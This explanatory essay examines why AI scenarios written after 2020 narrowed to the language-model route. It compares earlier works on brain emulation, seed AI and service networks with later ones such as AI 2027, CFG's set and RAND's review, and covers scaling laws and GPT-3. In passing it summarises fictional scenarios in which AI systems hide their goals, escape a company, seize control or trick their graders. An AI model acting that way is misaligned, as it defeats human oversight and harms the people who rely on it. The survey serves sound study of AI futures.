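# Why AI scenarios after 2020 stopped describing routes other than language models

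## Technical routes to advanced AI and what scenarios are for

An AI scenario describes how advanced AI might arrive and change the world, to help people prepare. "Advanced AI" usually means artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary. Some writers prefer "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone favoured this term in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) because a system could have such effects without reaching human-level thinking.

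Every such scenario assumes some way of building the AI, even if the writer doesn't state it. A technical route is a way of building advanced AI, identified by what the system is and how its makers produce it. Before 2020, writers described several routes. Some imagined scanned human brains running as software, others programs that evolve in simulated worlds, and others a network of many narrow services. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a program that had learned to continue text, and over the following years most new scenarios came to describe the growth of such programs. Whether the other routes really dropped out, and whether writers had good reason to drop them, depends on how the routes are distinguished from one another.

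### The language-model route and where it ends

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple computing units, that learns to predict text. Given the words "Pleased to meet", it should produce "you". When it guesses wrong, the training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, and the next guess is slightly better. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a widely read scenario, describes how a network trained on roughly one internet's worth of text comes to encode vast knowledge and can write in the manner of almost any author, because both help it predict.

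According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers now add a second stage, post-training, in which they refine the model on selected examples and then by reinforcement learning, rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. The reward may come from people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Developers then connect the model to tools such as a web browser and a memory to create an "agent" that can pursue a goal over many steps.

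The language-model route means reaching advanced AI by scaling up models that first learned to predict text, whatever training comes later. Many developers now include pictures and sound in pre-training, but a system stays on this route so long as a text-trained model remains its core. The same is true if the model is later trained with rewards. In *AI 2027*, a fictional company trains its model Agent-2 on video games, among many other tasks, and Agent-2 is still a language model. A game-playing agent that starts with no prior training and learns only by playing is on a different route, even if its network and rewards are similar to Agent-2's.

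This boundary is broad, which makes it easier to show that scenarios all describe one route. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes the gains since January 2025 increasingly to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from bigger models and more data. Someone could reasonably object that GPT-3 and a 2026 agent have little in common beyond their first stage of training, and that grouping them makes scenarios look more uniform than they are. But a narrower boundary would count each new training stage as a new route, so scenarios that share the same starting material, the same chips and mostly the same few companies would look diverse. The broad boundary is therefore better for asking what scenario writers left out.

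### The other routes

Whole brain emulation means running a scanned brain's structure as software. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) lists three required capabilities: scanning a brain in enough detail, interpreting the scan to build a software model, and simulating that very large model. Most participants at the workshop behind the paper thought the scan would have to resolve blocks of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Emulation would not require a theory of intelligence, only a good account of the brain's parts and how each affects its neighbours. But it would fail unless brains have a level of detail below which the finer chemistry stops mattering or can be summarised.

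*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that researchers still do not know which biological details an emulation must include. It also gives a test for distinguishing an emulation from a language model. A language model trained on someone's diary may imitate the writer convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. A true emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

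Brain-like learning borrows principles from the mind without copying any particular brain. *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (human-level AI), by Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019), treats a 2017 article by Brenden Lake and colleagues as the fullest statement of this approach. The machine would begin, as infants seem to, with a rough grasp of physical objects and other minds. It would build new concepts by combining old ones, learn models of cause and effect, and improve its own ability to learn. Proponents hoped such a machine would need little data, but how to engineer its starting abilities remained unsolved.

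In 2016, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues proposed a different approach, training an agent from scratch in a simulated world they called a kindergarten. A scripted teacher sets tasks in language and gives rewards. Unlike a language model, the agent learns language through interaction and not by pre-training on a mass of human text. The plan needed a world hard enough to force the agent to learn how to learn, and Gruetzemacher and Paradice noted that it lacked concrete proposals for other parts, including long-term memory.

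The evolutionary route uses a search process to design the AI. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, contrasted it with the "manual" approach, in which researchers work out the components of intelligence themselves. An AI-generating algorithm would discover the network's architecture and learning algorithm, and keep generating environments worth learning in. Clune cited Darwinian evolution as a precedent, since it is a simple process that produced human intelligence. But evolution operated across a whole planet, and the obvious worry is how much computation a substitute would take.

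Symbolic systems are older than any of these. Their designers write down facts and rules and program the machine to reason with them, often within a "cognitive architecture", a fixed plan of modules for memory, goals and action. Hybrid systems combine such parts with neural networks that learn from data. Both require designers to understand thinking well enough to specify at least some of it by hand.

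Human enhancement would raise people's abilities by biological means or by connecting their brains directly to computers, without creating an artificial mind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counted both methods among the paths to superintelligence. This route depends on biology and medicine, and a generation of enhanced children would take decades to grow up.

In a network of narrow services, many single-purpose programs together do what one general system would do. The network fits this list awkwardly because the term describes how the programs are arranged, not what kind of programs they are. If most of them are models trained on text, the network belongs to the language-model route; otherwise, it counts as another route.

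Specialists never agreed on how to rank the routes. Gruetzemacher and Paradice describe a 2009 workshop at which thirteen researchers tried to draw a common roadmap to human-level AI. The researchers tended to argue for roadmaps that matched their own work, and no common one emerged. The organisers instead compared the problem to a mountain with many possible paths, where it is hard to tell which is easiest.

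### Forecasts and scenarios

A writer who thinks one path is clearly the easiest may still have reason to describe another, because scenarios and forecasts serve different purposes. The UN's climate science panel, the IPCC (2007), distinguished forecasts, which indicate the outcomes considered most likely, from scenarios, which are coherent, plausible pictures of how the future might unfold, with no likelihood attached. The same distinction applies to AI. A scenario can't be badly calibrated, as a forecast can, but it fails if it is incoherent or doesn't help anyone prepare.

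Planners therefore usually work with a scenario set, a group of scenarios that together cover the uncertainty. *Scenario forecasting*, part of OTexts' online forecasting textbook, points out that any one scenario may be unlikely. The set is useful because it shows the range of possibilities and some of the extremes.

Britain's government chose its official AI scenarios for their diversity and their use in testing policies, rather than for their likelihood. According to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), officials built the original 2023 set from five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. They removed the incoherent ones, and experts voted for the five of the remaining 13 that they judged most diverse and informative. The office also deliberately left out any largely benign future so that every scenario would put policies under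 strain. The 2026 edition again gives no likelihoods and describes the scenarios as "stretching".

A scenario can be worth including even if it is unlikely. Let *p* be the probability that it occurs, *B* the loss that preparation would avert if it did, and *C* the cost of preparing. Preparation is worthwhile when *p* × *B* is greater than *C*. At a probability of 5%, the averted loss must be more than twenty times the cost. Sandberg and Bostrom made a version of this argument when they wrote that emulation could have such large economic effects that even a low probability merited investigation.

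Not every unlikely route needs a scenario, but one that would change what people ought to do deserves one. Gruetzemacher and Paradice say that traditional sets usually contain two to eight scenarios, so including one about emulation may mean leaving out one about, say, a collapse in investment. An official planning for unemployment may not care what sort of machine does the work, provided its abilities and price are the same.

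*AI 2027* complicates the distinction because its writers wanted both. Daniel Kokotajlo, its lead author, called it a "scenario forecast" on the Lawfare podcast, meaning one of many possible futures and the one that seemed most likely to the team. He added that with infinite time they would have portrayed a whole spread. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland said they tried to get the main points right and then filled in details they knew to be improbable. For instance, the particular goals they gave their fictional AIs had perhaps a 10 or 20% chance of being correct.

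Lifland also warned that a scenario can be unlikely as a whole even if its writer picks the likeliest outcome for each month. Suppose a wild event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month. The writer would never include it, yet the chance that it happens at least once in three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about two in three.

Something similar can happen across a whole literature. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the language-model route has an 80% chance of getting to AGI first and four other routes have 5% each. If five teams each write up their best guess, all five scenarios will develop the language-model route. None will cover the other routes, which have a combined 20% chance, even though no team has made a mistake. The result is a scenario monoculture, a body of scenarios that all develop the same route. It would be a poor set because each team chose only its own scenario and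 nobody chose the set as a whole.

### Three ways a route can be missing

A scenario develops a route when it works through the consequences: who builds the system, what it can do, and what goes wrong. It can fall short of this in three ways.

A scenario writer may never mention the technical route to advanced AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, which differ in whether AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Even in the stall scenario, where existing approaches hit fundamental limits and capabilities stay roughly where they were, no emulation project or simulated-world agent replaces those approaches.

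A writer may also mention other possibilities only in a caveat. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) warns that future frontier systems may not always share the architecture and training data of today's language models. But the five uncertainties behind its scenarios (capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics) don't include the kind of system, so no scenario is devoted to this possibility.

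The subtlest way to leave out another route is to treat it as something language models later discover. *AI 2027* counts a change of paradigm, such as the earlier switch from game-playing agents to language models, as "algorithmic progress". In its story, language-model agents make that progress 50% faster in early 2026 and three times as fast by January 2027. New designs can appear, and the leading company switches to a safer one in the more hopeful of the two endings, but they come from a laboratory where language models already do much of the research. That may be what to expect if language models become good researchers first, but it leaves out every future in which another route is developed independently of them, with different builders and different warning signs.

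The claim that other routes "vanished" from scenarios therefore needs testing. It is strictly true only if scenarios never mention them. If scenarios mention them only in caveats or as later discoveries, then writers remember the alternatives but no longer think them through. Researchers may also still be working on routes that scenarios leave out. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so that field is small but still active.

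### Two explanations for a narrowing

One explanation is that scenario writers reasonably came to see language models as a more likely route to advanced AI, and wrote accordingly. GPT-3 and its successors showed general abilities that few people had expected from text prediction. Researchers had also found regular "scaling laws" linking a model's performance to its size, data and computation, and no rival route had comparable evidence behind it.

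The rival explanation is herding or availability. Herding means following other people's judgments instead of one's own evidence, as when a writer adopts the language-model route because respected forecasters have. Availability means judging something more likely because it comes to mind easily, as language models do for a writer who uses them every day.

A justified update toward language models more naturally explains their dominance in forecasts than in scenario sets. Good evidence for one route is a reason to call it the most likely, but it justifies leaving the others out of a scenario set only if it makes them too improbable, or too irrelevant to what anyone should do, to be worth including.

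Both explanations can be true. The evidence might have justified raising the probability of the language-model route from one in three to four in five, and imitation and familiarity might have led writers to go further and treat it as the only route.

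## Which routes scenarios described before and after 2020

To help judge whether scenarios stopped describing other routes, this section compares seventeen works, six from before 2020 and eleven from 2021 onwards. The works describe how advanced AI might arrive or develop, and were either widely discussed in the field or produced by an institution for planners. Two of the later works were chosen instead because they seemed likely to contradict the idea that the range of routes had narrowed.

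This sample is selective and leans towards English-language writers who worry about AI risk. It deliberately includes exceptions, so their share of the sample doesn't indicate how common they are overall. Besides stories, it includes an engineering roadmap, a risk diagram, a survey and a literature review, because each sets out the futures its authors took seriously.

### Before 2020: emulated brains and unspecified machines

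Brain emulation got the fullest treatment. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap set out what the engineering would require but included much less about the world that would follow. The economist Robin Hanson described that world in *The Age of Em* (2016). He assumed emulation would arrive before any other human-level machine, then applied fairly standard economics to the result. In his scenario, employers can copy an emulated worker at will, so wages fall close to the cost of running one, and a small number of very productive people become the templates for most of the workforce. The economy doubles roughly every month.

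Hanson also expected emulation first because progress in AI research seemed slow. The AI researchers he asked typically thought their subfields had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human ability in twenty years. At a steady pace, covering the whole distance would take two to four centuries.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) compared five paths to superintelligence: AI, brain emulation, biological enhancement, brain–computer interfaces, and better networks of people and machines. Bostrom covered the last two fairly briefly, but he discussed the consequences of emulation as well as the engineering. He argued that the order in which scanning, modelling and computing power matured would affect how much warning the world got. He also considered what an economy of copied workers would be like and whether anyone should try to speed up emulation.

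The AI in the same book is much harder to picture. In Bostrom's takeover story, a "seed AI" that can improve its own design becomes very capable, conceals its plans and then acts on them. Bostrom discussed several ways of making such a system, including imitating evolution and borrowing from the brain, but the story is the same whichever one is used.

Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum's pathway model (2017) also includes a seed AI. They drew a fault tree, a diagram that traces a disaster back through the combinations of events needed to cause it. Roughly, catastrophe requires an AI to improve itself to superintelligence and the safeguards against it to fail. The diagram applies whether the seed AI is a neural network or a set of hand-written rules.

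Two works from 2019 focused more on how AI systems would be organised. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that automating AI research would produce a growing collection of services, with no need for a single agent pursuing its own goals. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) used a similar distinction in the survey for *Forecasting Transformative AI*, which asked when AI could do a given share of the tasks that people are paid to do, at least as well as a typical person. The survey had five scenarios: narrow systems together doing 50%, 90% or 99% of these tasks, and one broadly capable system doing 90% or 99% alone.

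The survey went to people at three AI conferences in summer 2018, and 164 completed it. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that narrow systems could collectively do 90% of tasks within 25 years, and that a single broad system could do so within 32.5 years. For 99% of tasks, the median was 50 years for both kinds of system.

One of the three events brought together researchers working on brain-inspired designs and on combinations of neural networks with symbolic reasoning. Its attendees expected all five scenarios sooner than attendees at the other two did, and with less uncertainty. Gruetzemacher and colleagues defined the scenarios by what systems could do and didn't ask how anyone would build the systems, so the results don't show whether these researchers expected their own approaches to succeed.

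### From 2021: stories about language models

Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021) is a year-by-year account of the near future, written about a year after GPT-3 came out. Companies train larger models on text and images, people talk to chatbots all the time, and governments and parties use the models for propaganda. The story stops in 2026, before AGI. It is clear what kind of AI the story describes, because Kokotajlo started from existing products and asked what bigger versions would do.

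Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the same starting point for a more dramatic forecast in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He counted the gains since GPT-2 from more computing power, better algorithms and the removal of obvious handicaps, such as a model's inability to use a computer. He predicted that another jump of that size would produce AI able to do an AI researcher's job by about 2027. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo led, then described a similar timetable almost month by month.

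Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World* (2022) is harder to classify. In it, a network escapes from a company and seizes control, and Branwen links many of the technical steps to real research papers. A partly evolutionary automated search helps produce the network, which learns from text along with many other tasks. The story belongs on the language-model route only because that route is defined broadly, and a stricter reader could call it a hybrid. It shows that a writer in 2022 could take GPT-3 very seriously without simply describing a larger GPT-3.

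Three of these works follow a single sequence of events, and *AI 2027* splits into its two endings only late, so none had much room to describe a second route. Scenario sets are a better test because they are meant to cover several possibilities.

### What the later sets vary

In 2025, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published *The future of AI*, a relatively elaborate set of five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI that does AI research drives rapid progress or progress levels off, and in whether one actor dominates or several compete.

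CFG built the set using morphological analysis, which combines listed uncertainties and discards incoherent results. Britain's government used the same method. CFG says it started with 25 parameters, 22 of which appear in its published lists. They include public backlash, a Chinese move on Taiwan, theft of model weights and whether people think AI is conscious. No parameter concerns what kind of system the AI is. The team kept nine, each with a yes or no answer, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations before pruning.

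The language-model route is already built into the parameters. One parameter is whether developers can get past the "data wall" by increasing the supply of useful, high-quality text at least fivefold, which matters a great deal for a language model but hardly at all for a brain scan. CFG also discarded futures in which the United States and China enter an AI arms race without AI that speeds up AI research at least threefold, on the grounds that governments wouldn't care enough. This seems reasonable for language models. But if a state laboratory had a working emulation, or an agent that had learned everything in a simulated world, either could set off an arms race before any AI had sped up research. The pruning rule would remove that future even if someone proposed it.

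No laboratory in the scenario called "Plateau" turns to brain-like systems, even though the problems it describes might be expected to lead to another route. Text runs short, and agents learn to trick the software that grades them. By late 2026 everybody wants models that learn more from less data, which is what proponents of brain-like systems had promised, but nobody knows how to make them. Early in 2027 a fictional company risks its future on a training run that uses five times more computation than any public model has used, plus a new mixture of next-word prediction and reinforcement learning. In one ending the run disappoints and investors pull out. In the other it succeeds, and a rival's open model soon gives hackers similar abilities.

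The team may have left the route out for a good reason. CFG chose parameters by "decision relevance", meaning that a change in one should alter major choices about investment, international agreements or safety research. A minister preparing for job losses may not need to know how the machine works, but safety researchers probably do, since they may learn very little about an emulated person from methods for inspecting a language model.

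CFG wasn't unusual in this: the Government Office for Science and the OECD also left the kind of system out of what they varied.

In 2025 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, tried to widen the discussion of AI futures, which it complained kept returning to a few trajectories, often with AGI, short timelines or centralised control. It proposed two alternatives. In "Tool AI", powerful systems with little independence give people many of the benefits expected of AGI. The other, "d/acc", is short for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration. Both are real alternatives that most scenario writers neglect. But when the institute announced them, it distinguished them by how independently the AI acts and who controls it, and either could run on language models.

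### Stagnation as the alternative

RAND, an American policy research organisation, reviewed the field in early 2026 in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which sorted expert opinion into three archetypes. "Scaling maximalists" expect bigger versions of current systems, along with AI-assisted research, to reach AGI as early as the late 2020s or early 2030s. *AI 2027* is RAND's main example of this view. "Paradigm shift advocates" think deep learning, the training of large neural networks, is a sound foundation but needs substantial new ideas, which could take until the 2030s or 2040s or well beyond. "Economic skeptics" may accept either technical forecast but doubt that companies and governments would change quickly even with AGI available.

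Sarma and colleagues write that whether current designs are sufficient is arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. They cite Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, as an advocate of a paradigm shift. He argues that language models lack an internal model of the world and can't plan. His proposed system would learn abstract representations by observing the world instead of predicting text, so it is a different route from language models.

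But the disagreement RAND describes is limited. All the paradigm shift advocates believe AGI will come through deep learning, so nobody in the three groups argues for emulation or human enhancement. The practical difference between the groups is mostly timing. RAND warns that policies designed for the maximalists' timetable could prove premature if the paradigm shift advocates are right. It doesn't consider whether a system like LeCun's would have different builders, need different hardware or fail in different ways.

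The authors say their main assumption is that investment, scaling and improvement will continue, though at varying rates. A technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, public backlash or regulation might bring another "AI winter", a long slump in progress and funding. Attention would then move, they write, from AGI timelines to innovation policy more generally. They "do not develop that alternative scenario in detail."

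These scenarios therefore treat stagnation as the alternative, but leave it undeveloped. CFG's bright ending to "Plateau" and the OECD's stall both assume that if language models stop improving, AI stops improving. That is plausible for the next few years, since a rival would need time to catch up. But someone who thinks language models are absorbing money and talent that would otherwise go to other routes might expect the opposite.

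RAND's researchers had language models write most of the prose, then checked and revised it. They found no sign that the models' errors biased the analysis in one direction, but watched for blind spots the models might share.

### Two works that kept the route open

One later scenario set does vary the route. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) used morphological analysis, as CFG did, but made "paradigm" one of its 14 dimensions. This dimension had three possible states: the current paradigm might scale all the way to advanced AI, it might succeed with something added, such as common-sense reasoning or genetic algorithms, or a new paradigm might be necessary. The 14 dimensions had 47 possible states in total, which gave 15,116,544 combinations.

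Respondents from AI companies, universities, government bodies and risk organisations gave 79 sets of scores for the likelihood of each state and 42 for its impact on security and stability. On average, they thought the hybrid paradigm most likely to produce advanced AI, at 0.72, followed by a new paradigm at 0.60 and the current one at 0.50. They rated the current paradigm the most worrying if it did produce advanced AI, with an impact score of 0.76, compared with 0.42 for the hybrid and 0.34 for a new one.

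Respondents rated each state separately, so these figures, which sum to 1.82, aren't shares of a single probability. Kilian and colleagues also recruited through forums and conferences, and some respondents had only a basic knowledge of the subject. The biggest difficulty is the word "hybrid". A language model that later learns from rewards and uses a calculator is arguably the current paradigm with something added, so many votes for a hybrid may have been votes for the language-model route. Timing also matters, because Kilian and colleagues posted the first version on 6 November 2022, a little over three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

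The paper turns scores into scenarios by averaging them in pairs and grouping pairs with similar values. For example, a general AI with a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive transition with a likelihood of 0.55 average 0.53. That can't be the probability of both happening, which can be no higher than the lower likelihood, 0.51. The method is still good for its purpose, which was to generate a variety of scenarios.

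The four scenarios differ in their technology. In "Balancing Act", international cooperation breaks down, big companies lose their lead, and scattered researchers find a new paradigm, possibly through quantum machine learning. Advanced AI arrives only after about 2062. In "Accelerating Change", AI advances by acquiring bodies, real or simulated. "Shadow Intelligent Networks" is closely modelled on Drexler's services, and its general abilities emerge unexpectedly as many modest machines communicate. "Emergence" is the only scenario in which the current paradigm leads to advanced AI, with a sudden jump in ability before 2042.

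The two teams used much the same method but got very different sets of scenarios. Morphological analysis varies only the factors a team chooses to list, and Kilian's team included the route as one of them.

The other exception comes from Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI. In 2025 Byrnes described a future in which language models level off as useful tools and somebody discovers a learning algorithm resembling that of the human cortex. Byrnes guesses that a human-level version could learn from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card. The new approach would go from seeming irrelevant to far surpassing people in two years at most. Tens of thousands of groups could then train such a system, so monitoring large data centres would achieve little. Whether or not this route is plausible, Byrnes has developed it by describing who could build the system, what hardware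 it would need, how quickly it would advance and why current policies would fail.

### The works compared

The table uses the earlier distinction between routes whose consequences a writer works through and routes mentioned only in a caveat. "Unspecified" means the scenario would read much the same however the AI was built. A dash means there is no notable mention of another route.

| Year | Work | Routes developed | Routes named only in a caveat |
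|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Sandberg and Bostrom, *Whole Brain Emulation* | Brain emulation | – |
| 2014 | Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | Unspecified self-improving AI; brain emulation; biological enhancement | Brain–computer interfaces; networks of people and machines |
| 2016 | Hanson, *The Age of Em* | Brain emulation | AI designed by programmers |
| 2017 | Barrett and Baum, pathway model | Unspecified self-improving AI | – |
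| 2019 | Drexler, *Reframing Superintelligence* | Network of services, largely unspecified | – |
| 2019 | Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Unspecified narrow and broad systems | – |
| 2021 | Kokotajlo, *What 2026 Looks Like* | Language models | – |
| 2022 | Branwen, takeover story | Language models, with evolutionary search | – |
| 2022 | Kilian and colleagues | Current, new and hybrid paradigms; network of services | – |
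| 2024 | Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness* | Language models | – |
| 2024 | Government Office for Science | Systems like today's language models | Other architectures and training data |
| 2025 | *AI 2027* | Language models | New paradigms, as discoveries by language models |
| 2025 | CFG | Language models | – |
| 2025 | Foresight Institute | Unspecified | – |
| 2025 | Byrnes, brain-like AI | Brain-like learning | Language models, as tools that fall short |
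| 2026 | OECD, four scenarios | Existing approaches at different speeds | – |
| 2026 | Sarma and colleagues | Existing approaches, with trends continuing | LeCun's design; neural networks with symbolic reasoning |

In this sample, the range of routes narrowed after 2020. Three of the six early works develop brain emulation as a route, but none of the eleven later works do. Language models or "existing approaches" are the only route developed in eight of the eleven later works, or in eight of nine without the two that were included as likely exceptions.

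However, the early variety came from a fairly small group. Sandberg, Bostrom and Drexler all worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Hanson was an associate there, so four of the six early works came from people affiliated with one institute. Oxford closed it in 2024. Some of the change may therefore reflect who was still writing rather than a shift of opinion across the field. The later works aren't independent of one another either. Kokotajlo led two of them, CFG lists *What 2026 Looks Like* among its inspirations and consulted the *AI 2027* team, and RAND thanks Kokotajlo and Kilian for feedback.

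### From unspecified to specific

The table also shows that much of the change came from later writers specifying a design that earlier works had left open, rather than from dropping a rival route. Four of the six early works centre on a machine of largely unspecified design. If Bostrom's seed AI were a language model, his scenario would look much like the darker ending of *AI 2027*, in which AI systems improve their successors, hide their goals and eventually take over.

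Early scenario writers also did not develop every route that researchers were pursuing. Agents raised in simulated worlds, evolved learning algorithms and symbolic systems all had advocates, but they mostly wrote research proposals. None of the six early works develops one of these routes into a scenario with its own builders, dangers and effects on society. These three routes were hardly in the sample to begin with, whereas emulation and biological enhancement, which Bostrom had discussed, disappeared from later scenarios.

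Naming a route let scenarios include specific chips, training costs and dates, which readers can check against events. Officials can also ask what they would do in a particular month. Barrett and Baum's fault tree allows neither. But if language models failed, their diagram would need almost no changes, while most of the detail in *AI 2027* would be useless. A scenario that names no route doesn't prepare anyone for emulation in particular, but at least it doesn't encourage them to assume that dangerous AI must come from a company with an enormous data centre.

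### Narrowing before GPT-3

Some of the narrowing came before 2020. In 2016 the safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for planning around "prosaic AGI", meaning AGI built with roughly existing techniques and without discovering anything fundamental about intelligence. He thought a large neural network might reproduce quick human judgments, and that a system combining it with memory and attention, trained by some form of reinforcement learning, might think at a human level.

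Christiano didn't need to show that this route was the most likely. If AGI came this way, it might come soon and leave less time to prepare. Researchers could also start work at once because the techniques already existed, whereas nobody can run experiments on an undiscovered algorithm. These are reasonable grounds for concentrating on one route, even for someone who thought it less likely than not. But they are much better grounds for choosing a research topic than for choosing which scenarios to describe.

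In Müller and Bostrom's 2012–2013 poll, none of the most-cited AI researchers picked brain emulation as a likely contributor, so the scenario writers' interest in it was already unusual. Gruetzemacher and colleagues ended their 2018 survey by showing respondents a chart on which the computation behind major AI results doubled every 3.5 months. They asked whether the trend would last and how much unlimited computing power would speed up research.

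These examples show scenarios narrowing towards neural networks and large amounts of computation, but not towards text. Christiano's sketch would fit an agent that learned by acting in a simulated world just as well as it fits GPT-3. The field seems to have narrowed first from many kinds of machine to large neural networks and then to language models, and GPT-3 can explain only the second step.

### Shorter horizons

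Time horizons also shortened, which accounts for some of the missing routes. Hanson was writing about roughly the next century, and Gruetzemacher's median respondents looked up to 50 years ahead. The later works mostly stop by about 2030. Bostrom, who took emulation seriously, was fairly confident in 2014 that it wouldn't succeed within about fifteen years, because several of the technologies it depends on didn't exist yet. A writer who accepts that judgment has no reason to include an emulated brain in a story that ends in 2027. Genetically enhanced children would still be in primary school by then, too young to work as scientists.

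The pattern holds within Kilian's set, where the new paradigm arrives after 2062 and the current one before 2042, but it doesn't hold for every route. Byrnes's brain-like learning algorithm doesn't require a brain scanner or years of waiting for enhanced children to grow up, and Byrnes thinks it could come at any time once somebody has the right idea. Short horizons are therefore a good reason to leave out emulation and enhancement, but a poor reason to leave out brain-like learning or agents that train from scratch on chips companies already own.

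The scenarios have short horizons partly because progress in language models persuaded writers that advanced AI might be close. Writers therefore chose 2027 or 2030, and those dates then helped to exclude the slower routes.

### Routes that people grant when asked

Byrnes also estimates that probably more than 95% of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance in 2025 saw language models as being on a smooth path to superintelligence. According to Byrnes, many of them readily agree, when asked directly, that AI methods might change in some important way before superintelligence arrives, but they answer other questions about the future of AI as though no such change were coming.

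Both remarks are one participant's judgment. Byrnes didn't run a survey, and someone who has spent years on a neglected route is likely to notice the neglect more than most people. Colleagues might also answer that they expect changes in the form of additions to language models, which would make their views consistent.

Still, some of the published work supports Byrnes. RAND's researchers treated whether current designs are adequate as the field's central dispute, then assumed for most of their analysis that current trends would continue. The Government Office for Science likewise included a caveat about other architectures but wrote no scenario based on it.

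## GPT-3, scaling laws and the scaling hypothesis

Some scenario writers had begun to favour large neural networks before 2020, but it wasn't yet clear what those networks would learn from. In 2020 OpenAI published two papers that did much to settle the question in favour of text. The first, in January, measured how steadily text prediction improves as models grow. The second, in May, described GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2.

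### How prediction improves with size

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of one) that could come next. Researchers measure its errors by its loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If it gave the right token a probability of one in ten every time, its loss would be ln 10, or about 2.3. A lower loss is better, but the loss can't reach zero because people's writing isn't perfectly predictable.

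Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable connection strengths in a network. Nearly all were Transformers, a design that lets the network refer directly back to any earlier token in a passage. With enough data and training, the loss *L* followed a power law in the number of parameters *N*:

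*L* ∝ *N*⁻⁰·⁰⁷⁶

Under the formula, doubling the number of parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, and increasing it tenfold cuts the loss by about 16%. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, is about 117 times as large as GPT-2, with 1.5 billion, and the formula gives a cut of about 30% for that increase. Returns diminish quickly, and halving the loss through size alone would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters.

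Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the amount of data and computation. The network's shape mattered much less. When the researchers varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, the loss changed by only a few percent. A company could therefore build a better model with more chips and more text, without a new idea about its design.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) recommended how to divide additional computation between model size and training data. With ten times the computation, a developer should make the model about five times bigger and train it on only twice as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, traces models as large as GPT-3 to this advice.

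In 2022 DeepMind revised the advice with its "Chinchilla" scaling laws, under which data should grow about as fast as the model. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, a forum post that applied the original laws to GPT-3's results, called that an inefficiently large amount of data, but according to the Chinchilla laws it was far too little for a model of that size. Gwern Branwen, who wrote the 2022 takeover story, predicted in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) that parameter counts would stop growing as a result. The revision changed the best mix of size and data, but loss still fell predictably with computation. The new laws also made the supply of text more important, which helps explain the "data wall" in CFG's scenarios.

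Kaplan and colleagues expected their laws to fail eventually. Beyond about a trillion parameters and 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, one of their formulas predicts a lower loss than another allows for the amount of data. A petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. They warned that these figures could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so by this estimate the trend might have had room for less than a threefold increase in compute. However, the contradiction arises because their training recipe adds data slowly, and a recipe with more data postpones it.

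### The GPT-3 experiments

Kaplan's laws describe loss, which matters only if lowering it makes models more useful. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested what models with lower loss could do in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same number of tokens. The name GPT-3 usually refers to the largest.

Before GPT-3, researchers usually adapted a language model to each new task by training it further on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues left the model's parameters unchanged and put the examples in the prompt. A prompt might pair France with Paris and Spain with Madrid, then end with Brazil, and the model would have to continue the pattern with Brasília. They tested each task with no examples, with one, and with as many as would fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100.

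Accuracy changed most sharply with model size on arithmetic. Given examples, the largest model got every two-digit addition right and 80% of three-digit additions. The next largest, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit sums right only about half the time and every harder kind of problem less than 10% of the time. To check for memorisation, Brown and colleagues searched the training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions in their test and found 17. The model also made mistakes such as failing to carry a one.

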